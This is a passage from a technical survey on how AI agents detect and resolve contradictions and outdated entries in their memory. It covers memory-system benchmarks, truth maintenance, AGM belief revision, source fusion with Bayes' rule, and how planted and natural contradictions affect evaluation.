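| Middle | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| Far | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

Starting from home, the chance of being home after two floats is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41 in the first world. In the second it is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.526 × 0.475, which is also 0.41. Shaw and colleagues prove that the probabilities of all observations are the same in both worlds for every sequence of actions. An agent that cares only about what it will observe is not harmed by confusing the two worlds, but an agent that wants to reach the middle state can be, because the best plan may depend on which world it is in.

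*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that an observer can reconstruct an approximation of the world from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent, even if the agent sees only part of that world. This is consistent with the limit above because the theorem assumes that the agent is good at goals defined by the world's real states. If those goals require different behaviour in two worlds, an agent that behaves identically in both cannot be good at them in both. An observer therefore cannot use the theorem to detect a difference that has never affected the agent.

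### Sensors, actions and outside knowledge

An extra sensor is the most direct source of new information, and the agent may need it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a wax model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The camera still removed only 15 percent of the uncertainty about the current temperature. Yet the controller lifted the pan in all 20 trials, probably because the model had learned that doing so reduces the danger. It intervened earlier than the controller with infrared, and at more variable temperatures.

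When the sensor is unavailable, an agent can compensate by being more cautious, but it may then block more safe actions. In the rice task, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 12 percent of spill-causing movements would get through. The camera-only controller and the one with touch then each spilled in 14 percent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only controller allowed it in only 18 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the one with touch.

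A new action helps when its result would differ between the possible worlds. A single attempt to open door B in the evening without a badge would show which building the robot is in. *On the Capability Separation* includes a case in which one action identifies the environment, and *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) gives conditions, including enough variation in the actions, under which an agent can learn both the state and how actions change it. No action is enough to tell Shaw and colleagues' two worlds apart, so the agent needs a sensor that distinguishes middle from far, or someone who already knows how the world works.

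### "Missing" and "unknown"

A check can establish a conflict from the clashing claims alone, but to establish that something is missing, it has to search everywhere the item could be. If the search is incomplete, the correct verdict is "unknown". *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (2026) usefully frames this in terms of which conclusions hold in every complete world compatible with the observations. If door B needs a badge in some of those worlds but not in others, the observations do not determine whether it needs one.

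Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, turn this distinction into explicit rules. They check agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a language-model agent can load for a particular job. Their program compares what a package declares with what it actually does. When it finds a declared behaviour and a matching implementation, it gives one of these verdicts:

- **Supported:** every required condition and effect agrees.
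- **Contradicted:** at least one of them conflicts.
- **Unknown:** the evidence is incomplete.
- **Not applicable:** the declaration, such as an optional example, does not require any implementation.

Suppose the documentation lists JSON as the default format for an export command. If the code sets the default to CSV and uses that default, the verdict is "contradicted". If the program cannot determine which default the code uses, the verdict is "unknown".

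The program reports a behaviour as missing only if it has a complete "coverage certificate". This requires that it has listed every relevant place to look and checked them all, that the evidence for each entry it relies on is complete, and that no partial match remains unresolved.

Meng and colleagues tested these rules on 633 packages, in which reviewers had marked 442 inconsistencies. The full program made 858 reports, 278 of them false. Without the certificate, it made 5,792 reports, 5,039 of them false. Removing the certificate did not change the share of marked inconsistencies that the program found on one of the two collections of packages, and raised it only from 55.8 to 56.9 percent on the other.

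Behaviour that was declared but not implemented was still harder to find than conflicts, with an F1 score of 56.7 percent against 68.4 percent. Certificates can also be wrong. The researchers examined 46 false reports of undeclared behaviour, and 32 of them came from incomplete coverage or from a failure to recognise two names for the same thing.

Under the same rules, a program can read all six claims in the delivery robot's memory and certify that none mentions a badge, but it cannot certify that the robot's network lacks this information. Nobody can list everything the network's weights represent, so a failed probe leaves the verdict at "unknown". Calling the missing claim a gap also requires a list of what the deliveries depend on, which must come from outside the robot, for example from the building's access rules.

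## Conflicting and out-of-date entries in an agent's memory

Since a program can read every entry in an agent's written memory, many memory systems have built-in checks for contradictions and stale entries. Language models usually both extract the claims and check them, so these systems can make the readout errors described earlier.

### The memory pipeline

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot, and the caretaker sends it the message "I've shut B, the hinge is broken." A typical memory system processes the message in five steps:

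1. **Extract.** A language model turns the message into short claims, such as "door B is closed", usually with a date.
2. **Embed.** A neural network converts each claim into a vector, so that texts about similar things have nearby vectors.
3. **Retrieve.** The system finds the few stored entries whose vectors are closest to the new one.
4. **Classify.** A model compares the new claim with these entries and decides whether it is new, a repetition, an update or a conflict.
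5. **Rewrite.** The system adds the claim and may also replace, delete or invalidate an old entry.

When the robot later has to answer a question or plan a route, the system retrieves the entries closest to the question and puts them in the answering model's prompt.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared four systems that differ mainly in the last two steps. Older versions of Mem0 have a model decide whether to add a claim as a new entry or use it to update an existing one. Graphiti keeps the old claim but marks it as no longer valid, and LangMem updates entries in place. ERASE, a research method, has a model keep, rewrite or delete each of the five nearest entries before storing the new claim.

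This design can miss conflicts because the system compares a new claim only with the entries it retrieves. If the system classifies entries in pairs, it will also miss conflicts that appear only when three entries are considered together, like the one in the family-tree example.

### Checks at writing and at reading

A write-time check handles each conflict once, before any question depends on it, but it has to detect that two statements are about the same fact. Murshed tested this with facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. One program identified repeated facts by matching the subject's exact name. Its first search result was current for 97 percent of questions when every statement used the full name, but for 17 percent when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching names by similar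 spelling raised this to 71 percent, and also applying that matching to the question raised it to 83 percent.

A write-time check can also destroy correct entries. When ERASE used the small model Qwen2.5-14B to make its decisions, it deleted facts about people whom the new statement did not mention. For 13 percent of the facts tested, its search results then contained no version of the fact. A filter for duplicates can also prevent the check from running, because it can easily misclassify a contradiction as a duplicate. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a detector caught only 98 of 200 contradictions because such a filter had already rejected 206 of the 400 entries.

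A read-time check leaves old entries in place and compares them with newer ones when a question arrives. In the method from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the model first lists, in order, every statement that set or changed a relevant value, then notes any derived values whose inputs have changed, and then answers. This preserves the history, but the model has to resolve the conflict again for each question and may resolve it differently each time. The check also can't detect a conflict if the search returns only the old entry.

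A memory system can mark outdated entries correctly and still return them in searches. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated claims as invalid when new ones arrived, but its default search did not use those marks. The first search result was current for 35 percent of questions by default, and for 83 percent after Murshed changed the search to use the marks.

For simple updates, keeping only the newest value of each fact can work as well as a more elaborate method. In a test reported in *TEPA* (2026), it scored 89 percent, the same as TEPA's own system for revoking old memories, while keeping everything scored 58 percent. The updates in this test stated the new value directly, which people often don't do.

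### Conflicts that nobody states

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, studied what they call implicit conflicts, in which a later statement makes an earlier belief untenable without denying it. They distinguish two types:

- **Direct conflict:** both statements concern the same attribute. A user who once gave Seattle as their home later talks about arranging utilities for a new Portland apartment.
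- **Propagated conflict:** a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. A user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions having broken a leg.

To build the benchmark, the researchers had a language model write an earlier statement and then a later one that undermined it. Another model filtered the pairs, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers expanded each statement into a conversation and placed both conversations among unrelated ones, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens. They made 400 scenarios, half of each type, with three questions per scenario:

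- **Recognition:** "Does the user still commute by cycling?"
- **False premise:** "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The model has to reject the premise.
- **Application:** "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" The question doesn't mention cycling or the injury, but a good plan has to take the injury into account.

A language model scored the 1,200 answers and agreed with human judges 95.8 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for direct conflicts and the second for propagated ones. The last four rows are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype.

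| System | Recognition | False premise | Application | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42.0 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
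| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Six other models and systems scored between 2.6 and 14.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, recognised 92 percent of direct conflicts when asked about them, but rejected the same outdated beliefs only 30 percent of the time when a question assumed they were true. It did worse on propagated conflicts for every kind of question.

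In LightMem, such failures arose both when the system updated its memory and when it answered questions. When a new statement arrived, the matching old one was among the three nearest entries in 60.5 percent of cases, but the system judged only 3.3 percent of those old entries to need an update. It therefore acted on about 2 percent of the conflicts. Its search returned the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the premise questions, but its answer was wrong in 99 percent of those cases.

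Two features of STALE limit what its scores mean. Some of the conflicts are plausible inferences, not strict contradictions. In one example, the user finds a bark scorpion in their boot, which is supposed to show that they no longer live in Portland, although they could be on holiday. Every question also concerns an outdated belief, so the benchmark cannot measure a system's false-alarm rate, and a system that discarded old beliefs too quickly would not lose points.

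### CUPMEM and checks on the finished answer

CUPMEM sorts memories into a fixed scheme of topics, such as health and location. It extracts possible changes from each new conversation and looks for old entries on the same topic and on topics the change might affect. After a house move, for example, it also examines entries about commuting. A model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. Only entries that remain active can serve as current facts in an answer.

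With the same underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Averaged over the two types of conflict, the gain was largest on questions with a false premise (76.5 points) and smallest on application questions (about 31 points). CUPMEM did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on application questions. It scored 32 percent on those involving direct conflicts, even though it recognised 91 percent of such conflicts. Evidently, an agent may not use a correction in its plans even when its memory has been corrected.

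Sun and He (2026) point out in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* that an answer can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. For example, weekend suggestions for a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin may still assume the user lives in Seattle without saying so. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers by extracting their premises, it found the outdated premise in 88 percent of answers to recognition questions and all answers to premise questions, but in only 38 percent of answers to application questions. Sun and He therefore added a check that lists what has changed about the user and tests whether the draft fits each current value.

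They ran the whole STALE benchmark with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. It scored 39.5 percent with retrieved excerpts alone and 73.6 percent after their system checked and rewrote its answers. The first figure is not comparable with the table, because Claude received only about 5,700 tokens per question, and the excerpts included both the old and the new statement only 58 percent of the time. Questions with false premises were again the hardest. Before the check, Claude scored 21.5 percent on those involving direct conflicts and 12.5 percent on those involving propagated ones. More capable models have since appeared, so neither study gives the current best score.

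The system treats a belief as outdated only if it has a quotation for the old value and a later quotation for the new one. The quotations show which statement came first, but not whether the second replaces the first. Sun and He gave this step 290 pairs in which the second statement did not replace the first, and it accepted all of them. A language model has to judge whether the value has changed, and it proposed a change in only 3 of 237 cases where nothing had changed. An earlier version of the system raised many more false alarms and lowered accuracy on a set of ordinary memory questions from 86 to 72 percent.

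### Truth maintenance

Comparing claims by their content is a poor way to find propagated conflicts. "Door B is closed" contradicts "door B is open", but it doesn't contradict "the parcel will arrive by 10:15", which doesn't mention a door and could still be true if there is another route to the lab. The robot's reason for expecting the parcel on time connects the closed door to the arrival claim, so the memory has to record that reason.

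Jon Doyle described a program for keeping such records, a truth maintenance system, in 1979. It stores each claim together with one or more sets of reasons. For the robot, the records might be:

| Claim | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Door A is open | observation |
| Door B is open | observation |
| The goods lift is running | observation |
| The robot can reach the lab | doors A and B are open, *or* the goods lift is running |
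| The parcel will arrive by 10:15 | the robot can reach the lab |

A claim is "in" if at least one complete set of reasons for it holds, and "out" otherwise. When door B closes, the first set of reasons for reaching the lab fails, but the claim stays in because the lift still supports it. If the lift then stops, the claim goes out, and so does the arrival time, which depends on it. The program still stores both claims, so if the caretaker reopens the door, they come back in without any new reasoning.

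A reason can also require that some other claim be out. The robot may believe that door B is open because it saw the door open at nine and has no later report that it closed. The program must also reject circular support. If the arrival time also counted as a reason for believing that the robot can reach the lab, the two claims could support each other and both stay in after every route had closed.

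Doyle's system received the reasons for each conclusion from the program that drew it, but a language-model agent's notes rarely include reasons. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, try to reconstruct them from conversations. Their system, StateGraph, picks pairs of claims that may be connected and asks a model whether the second would still be true if the first were false and everything else stayed the same. If not, the dependency is strict, and when the first claim later becomes false, StateGraph withdraws the second unless it has independent support. If the first claim only contributes to the second, StateGraph marks the second as uncertain when the first becomes false.

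The researchers wrote 50 test cases and measured how accurately each system identified the claims that a change should invalidate. For claims one step away from the change, StateGraph had an F1 score of 82.7 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for their version of CUPMEM. For chains of three or more steps, StateGraph scored 75.1 percent and CUPMEM 49.1 percent. A version of StateGraph that withdrew every claim it could reach, including those with other support, wrongly invalidated 25.0 percent of the claims that should have stayed, up from 5.2 percent.

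This evidence is encouraging but limited. StateGraph's first step proposed only 62.5 percent of the true dependencies. The same model proposes and verifies dependencies, so it may repeat its mistakes. On STALE, which other researchers built, StateGraph scored 52.0 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for the reimplemented CUPMEM.

### What a revision should preserve

Dependency records show what else an agent should withdraw after it gives up a claim, but not which claim to give up. The standard theory of this choice is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) traces how the theory developed from work on programs like Doyle's.

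In AGM, K is the set of everything an agent believes, including all logical consequences. K + α adds the claim α and whatever follows, even if the result is contradictory. K − α removes enough beliefs that α no longer follows. Revision, written K * α, accepts α while keeping the beliefs consistent, and the Levi identity defines it in two steps:

K * α = (K − ¬α) + α

The agent first gives up enough beliefs that it no longer believes α is false, and then adds α. The result must satisfy the theory's six basic postulates.

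| Postulate | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * α contains all its consequences | The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. |
| Success | α ∈ K * α | The agent accepts the new claim. |
| Inclusion | K * α ⊆ K + α | It adds nothing except α and what follows from α and its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | if ¬α ∉ K, then K + α ⊆ K * α | If α is compatible with the old beliefs, it gives none of them up. |
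| Consistency | K * α is consistent if α is | Revision never introduces a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | if α ≡ β, then K * α = K * β | Equivalent claims have the same effect, however they are worded. |

Some faults in memory systems are violations of these conditions. ERASE violated vacuity when it deleted facts compatible with the new statement. A system that updates an entry after reading "Marcelo Ebrard" but not after reading "Ebrard" violates the idea behind extensionality.

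The postulates don't always determine which belief to give up. Suppose the robot believes that the parcel is in the mail room and that the mail room is in the north wing, and then learns that the parcel is not in the north wing. It can satisfy all six postulates by giving up either belief. AGM therefore also needs a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief, known as epistemic entrenchment. The robot should rank its beliefs about the building's layout above its beliefs about a parcel's position.

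The success postulate requires the robot to believe the newest claim, so it is a bad rule for the clerk's mistaken note. AGM describes how an agent accepts a claim once it has decided to trust it.

AGM also suits new information about an unchanged world better than information about a change, as Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in 1991. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of doors A and B is open, but not which. If it learns that A has been open all along, it should conclude that B is closed. If instead the caretaker now opens A, B may be open or closed. In both cases, "door A is open" is compatible with the robot's existing beliefs, so vacuity requires the robot to keep believing that exactly one door is open, which is right only in the first case.

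### Changes, errors and conditions

A memory system therefore has to work out why two entries conflict. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, test three possibilities:

- **Dynamic:** the user's situation changed, for instance because they moved house. The later entry is correct.
- **Static:** a later statement contradicts a fact that can't change, such as the user's birthplace. The benchmark counts the earlier entry as correct.
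- **Conditional:** both entries are correct under different conditions. The user prefers coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

Always keeping the newest entry resolves only dynamic conflicts correctly. But the label for static conflicts is debatable, since a real user who mentions a different birthplace may be correcting an earlier mistake.

The benchmark simulates 12 users with about 52 conversations each and includes about 124 questions per user. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of questions the system answered correctly, and the second is the percentage for which the entry supporting the right answer was among its top three search results.

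| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36 / 52 | 26 / 36 | 71 / 81 |
| LangMem | 50 / 78 | 19 / 32 | 16 / 20 |
| Letta | 40 / 54 | 22 / 42 | 84 / 90 |
| MemOS | 38 / 55 | 44 / 57 | 84 / 89 |
| Mem0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 29 | 77 / 82 |
| Memobase | 41 / 59 | 42 / 53 | 24 / 30 |

LangMem was the best at following changes and the worst at preserving conditions. For at least 28 percent of the dynamic questions, it retrieved the right entry but still gave a wrong answer. In most other cases, answers were wrong mainly because the supporting entry was missing from the results.

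A missing result can mean that the system never stored the claim, or that it stored the claim and failed to find it. MemConflict doesn't separate the two directly, but it reports that increasing the number of results from two to five made no difference to Memobase on conditional questions, so Memobase probably had not kept the conditions in a usable form. Searching the whole memory file for the claim would show whether it was stored.

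### Identical first results, different answers

StaleBench separates retrieval from answering more sharply. Murshed first checks whether the top result is current, outdated or about the wrong fact, then whether the top five mix current and outdated versions. Finally, he gives those five results to a language model and scores its answer.

Two of Murshed's test programs returned the same first result for all 468 questions. One overwrote old versions of a fact, while the other kept them all. He built the latter only as a control, to see what the results after the first one contribute.

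| | Overwrites old versions | Keeps all versions |
|---|---|---|
| First result is current | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Top five mix current and outdated versions | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B answers correctly | 98.3 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.6 answers correctly | 97.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with years shown | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GLM-4.6, with years shown | 97.2 | 95.7 |

Since the first results were identical, the other four must have caused the 65.6-point difference for Qwen. Without dates, a model that reads "Sagan rides for TotalEnergies" and "Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe" has no good way to choose between them. The order of the results also had a large effect. Moving the newest match to the top made Qwen's answers 22.9 points less accurate than with plain similarity search, but presenting the same results in reverse order made them 13.9 points more accurate.

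Showing the year nearly closed the gap for both models, so an agent can keep its old entries if it also keeps their dates and passes them to the model. Neither version of Mem0 that Murshed tested returns these dates. Graphiti does, but its default search discards them. Dates also only help if newer claims are more likely to be true, and the main test was built so that they were.

### Sources that disagree

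The clerk's note is wrong, even though it is newer than the robot's original entry. When nothing shows which of two claims is right, the robot should keep both, record where each came from and mark the parcel's location as disputed. It might then look in the mail room.

*MoM* (2026) tests this approach on 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object, with no reason to prefer either, and a later check settled which location was right. A system that recorded the dispute reported it every time before the check and gave the right location 97.9 percent of the time afterwards. A store that kept all the text detected the conflict in 96.4 percent of cases but was right only 57.1 percent of the time after the check. The system therefore has to keep both claims, record that they conflict, and later record that the conflict is over. In *CALM* (2026), a strong conflict can lead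 the system to replace the old claim, while a weaker one leaves both in place with a link between them.

If the agent has to act before anyone can check, it can use what it knows about each source. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, simulated 480 people, each with a profile, a planner, self-reports, an activity log and data from a device. These sources err in characteristic ways. Planners overstate what people will do, for example, and devices miss days. The most successful methods learned from labelled examples how often each source reports each value when the truth is known, and then combined the reports with Bayes' rule:

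P(v | reports) ∝ P(v) × Πₛ P(report of source s | v)

Suppose a delivery sheet and a schedule both place a parcel in the lab, while a camera shows it in the mail room. If the parcel is in the lab, the sheet and the schedule each list it there 95 percent of the time. If it is in the mail room, each wrongly lists it in the lab 40 percent of the time. The camera is right 98 percent of the time. With equal starting probabilities, the lab has a relative weight of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.018 and the mail room has 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 0.157. The parcel is therefore about 90 percent likely to be in the mail room, although two of the three sources place it in the lab.

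In the simulation, a majority vote was right about 69 percent of the time, while the best single source for each question was right 77.3 percent of the time. The best learned method reached 80.3 percent and the best prompted language model 70.0 percent, but the learned method had the advantage of labelled examples from the same simulation. The learned method was also better at declining to answer when the evidence was poor. It answered 78.3 percent of the questions and got 85.3 percent of those right, whereas the best language model answered 95.4 percent and got 71.0 percent of those right.

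The formula assumes that, given the truth, the sources err independently. If the clerk copied the delivery sheet from the schedule, the two are effectively one source, and the robot should count their shared claim only once. It can do this only if its memory records where the clerk got the information.

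## Testing whether a check finds real contradictions

To test a check, researchers need cases where they already know which claims conflict. They can then measure its detection rate (the share of contradictions it flags), its false-alarm rate and its coverage. The results depend heavily on where the cases come from. Researchers can plant contradictions, write documents about an invented world whose facts they have chosen, ask people or language models to judge which claims conflict, or collect contradictions that arose naturally.

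### Planted contradictions

A researcher can plant a contradiction by changing or adding one claim in a consistent set. This takes little effort, and the researcher knows exactly where both conflicting claims are. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* to trace how agents lose track of a conflict. They took the documents for 11 business-review tasks and changed a recurring number, such as a company's revenue, in some places but not in others, which created 73 conflicts. Agents working alone retrieved both numbers in 50.2 percent of cases but reported the conflict in only 16.2 percent. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading, its workers together retrieved both numbers in 68.7 percent of cases, but the lead received both in only 24.4 percent and reported the conflict in 13.2 percent. The agents had only the ordinary task instructions,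 so these rates probably understate how many conflicts they could find if asked to look for them.

Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code for the same computer hardware designs with a real bug and with a planted one. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 planted ones. One likely reason is that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol. The models also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs in both conditions, a problem that planting more bugs would not reveal.

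A reviewer might also notice the odd wording of a planted contradiction without noticing the contradiction itself. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers. Human raters judged that 34 percent of a sample of 50 did not fit the neighbouring sentences. All the review systems did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones.

One exception is *DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that look for the causes of faults in data pipelines. GPT-5 found the cause of 43 percent of planted faults and 70 percent of real ones. Three models ranked in the same order on both kinds, although there were only ten real incidents and their fault types did not overlap with the planted ones. A test with planted faults may therefore rank systems correctly but give a poor estimate of how often they succeed in practice. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) similarly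 concludes that a score for a detector of language models' false statements depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and may not carry over to another benchmark.

### Rules and random walks

Jwa and colleagues tested the same kind of check on planted contradictions and on natural errors. Their checks run on a compact context, the small set of facts their system selects from a knowledge graph to answer a question.

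The rule-based check uses the kinship rules of CLUTRR, a benchmark of computer-generated family stories, to compose relations. One rule is that the father of a person's sibling is also that person's father.

Most knowledge graphs come without such rules, so the learned check relies on its counts from random walks. Suppose a graph stores that Sam is Mia's father and also that Mia is Sam's sister. The program looks up walks that followed a single "sister" link, leaving out those whose ends have no stored relation, because graphs omit many true facts. Suppose 1,200 walks remain, none of them joined a father to his child, and 22 relations are possible. Adding one to each relation's count then gives "father" a probability of 1/1,222, or about 0.0008, which makes the claim that Sam is Mia's father very suspicious.

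Each context gets the score of its most suspicious fact. The program then calculates the share of consistent contexts of similar size that look at least as suspicious. It does the same for a second score, based on relation vectors, and uses the smaller share. Jwa and colleagues set the threshold so that the check would flag about 1 percent of consistent contexts. The rule for single-valued relations works separately.

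They planted contradictions in contexts from CLUTRR and from two sets of questions about Freebase, a large knowledge graph. PathQuestion has questions made from templates, and WebQSP has questions written by people. The table gives the percentage of contradictory contexts that each check flagged.

| Benchmark | Planted contradiction | Rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | reversed family relation | 99.9 | 99.9 |
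| CLUTRR | wrong relation between more distant relatives | 99.8 | 87.6 |
| PathQuestion | reversed family relation | no rules | 100.0 |
| PathQuestion | person made the parent of their own grandparent | no rules | 100.0 |
| WebQSP | reversed relation | no rules | 96.8 |
| WebQSP | reversed relation that runs through an unnamed record | no rules | 83.0 |
| WebQSP | second value for a single-valued relation | no rules | 96.4 |

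The learned check thus caught between 83 and 100 percent of each kind, and it flagged at most 0.8 percent of consistent compact contexts.

### Coverage and false alarms

For a path check, these detection rates apply only to facts with a second path. Planting a reversed relation automatically creates one, because the true fact about the same two people is still there. Every planted contradiction in the table except the second values had a second path because of how it was planted.

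Ordinary facts rarely have a second path. Jwa and colleagues counted 17,881 facts between named entities in their compact contexts for WebQSP and CWQ, a harder question set built from WebQSP, counting a fact again in each context where it appeared. Only 451 of these, or 2.5 percent, had a second path. The single-value rule could check another 399, raising coverage to 4.8 percent.

The false-alarm rate was low for the same reason. Averaging over facts that the check could not judge made it look much more reliable than it was. Among 1,369 consistent WebQSP contexts used for calibration, only 37 had a second path. The check flagged 27 percent of those 37 and none of the rest, so its overall rate was below 1 percent. In the test contexts for WebQSP and CWQ, it flagged 27.6 percent of the facts that had a second path and were not confirmed errors.

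The result was better on PathQuestion. At least one fact had a second path in 26.9 percent of those compact contexts, and the check raised no false alarms there. PathQuestion's family relations may be more regular than the mixture of relations in WebQSP questions.

Giving the check more facts does not solve the problem. A method called SubgraphRAG selects 100 facts for each WebQSP question, and in 92.7 percent of these larger contexts at least one fact has a second path. But when Jwa and colleagues planted reversed relations in 165 of them, the learned check flagged only 1.2 percent, the same share as before. Large contexts contain more combinations of relations that are rare but true, so a false fact no longer stands out.

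### Natural errors in the same graphs

To find natural errors, Jwa and colleagues compared facts in the WebQSP and CWQ graphs with Wikidata, another large knowledge base. They confirmed 18 errors in the compact contexts. Only two of these had a second path. The check flagged both, but it gave the same score to seven facts labeled correct.

They then built denser contexts of up to 20 facts around individual claims. The check could judge 24 of 25 confirmed errors and flagged all 24, but it also flagged 99.4 percent of the correct facts it could judge. As with probes, a high score means little without a baseline. A program that flagged everything would have done about as well here, and the AUC was 0.52, close to chance.

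The labels are also uncertain because language models made them. Fixed rules compared each fact with Wikidata, language models judged the cases the rules could not settle in two passes, and a model broke ties. The model that made the first pass had also drafted the rules. When GPT-5 judged the cases again, it found 41 errors in the compact contexts instead of 18, and only 15 errors appeared in both sets of labels. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.53, so the disagreement affects the number of errors more than the conclusion about the check. Jwa and colleagues warn against reusing the labels as verified facts. They also leave open whether the check can detect natural errors in compact contexts, because the check had evidence about only two such errors.

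A check's results also depend on where researchers plant the error. The contradictions in the table entered the context after the system had selected its facts. In another test, Jwa and colleagues put false facts into the graph before selection. None of 179 reversed WebQSP relations reached a compact context, so the check had succeeded on contradictions that its own system would hardly ever meet. False facts did get selected when the researchers replaced the object of a fact needed for the answer. The check caught 2 of 1,132 such cases, and the system gave an undetected wrong answer to 43.1 percent of the questions.

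### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for contradictions that nobody had planted. In one example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article gives his date of birth as February 1902, which would make him 34. To find the conflict, a checker has to retrieve Costa's article, calculate his age in 1936 and be reasonably confident that both articles are about the same person.

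Their system, CLAIRE, uses a language model to search for related passages, distinguish people or things with the same name and give each fact an inconsistency score. The researchers ran it on 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as contradictions, or 3.3 percent of the sample. This is a lower bound for the sample, because nobody searched the other 656 facts for contradictions that CLAIRE had missed. The 99 percent confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error, is 1.6 to 5.0 percent.

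Twenty-three contradictions are too few to compare systems, so the researchers built a larger test set, WikiCollide. They started with 89,300 facts from important articles and used a simple language-model filter to keep 1,880 suspicious ones. They then removed facts that did not match their source paragraphs, which left 955. Annotators judged 34.7 percent of these inconsistent. On the half reserved for testing, CLAIRE had an AUC of 75.1 percent, and two simpler systems had 73.0 and 72.2 percent. All three used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may do better.

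Natural contradictions also introduce biases. The filter discarded any contradiction it failed to detect, which probably made the test set easier. Annotators saw evidence that CLAIRE had collected, which may have favoured CLAIRE. A "consistent" label is weaker than an "inconsistent" one, because it means only that the annotator found no conflict in the passages provided (21 on average).

Some cases have no clear answer. If one article gives a population as 4.8 million and another as 5 million, an annotator has to decide whether rounding explains the difference. The automatic systems often raised false alarms over rounded numbers, facts about different dates and people who shared a name, all of which are likely to appear in an agent's memory.

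Collecting natural contradictions without a filter yields very few. Annotators found 94 pairs of contradictory sentences while working on documents for *eTracer* (2026), a system that links statements to their sources. Only 24 of these pairs were in the test set, so each answer changes the score by about four percentage points. Half of the 24 required information from several sentences, which a check that compares sentences in pairs would struggle to use.

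### Most flags can be false even with a good check

The share of contradictions in WikiCollide is about ten times that in the random sample from Wikipedia. This difference greatly affects the share of flags that are correct. It hardly affects detection and false-alarm rates, because researchers calculate the first from contradictory facts and the second from consistent ones.

Suppose a check detects 90 percent of contradictions and flags 5 percent of consistent facts. The table shows what would happen if we ran it on 10,000 facts, 3.3 percent of which conflict with another fact.

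| | Contradictory | Consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 297 | 484 | 781 |
| Not flagged | 33 | 9,186 | 9,219 |
| Total | 330 | 9,670 | 10,000 |

Only 297 of the 781 flags (38 percent) are correct. If 34.7 percent of the facts were contradictory, as in WikiCollide, more than 90 percent of the same check's flags would be correct.

Catching every contradiction would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 38 to about 41 percent. Cutting false alarms from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 75 percent. The learned check had a false-alarm rate of 27.6 percent on WebQSP and CWQ facts with a second path. At that rate, 11 percent of flags would be correct here, even if the check caught every contradiction.

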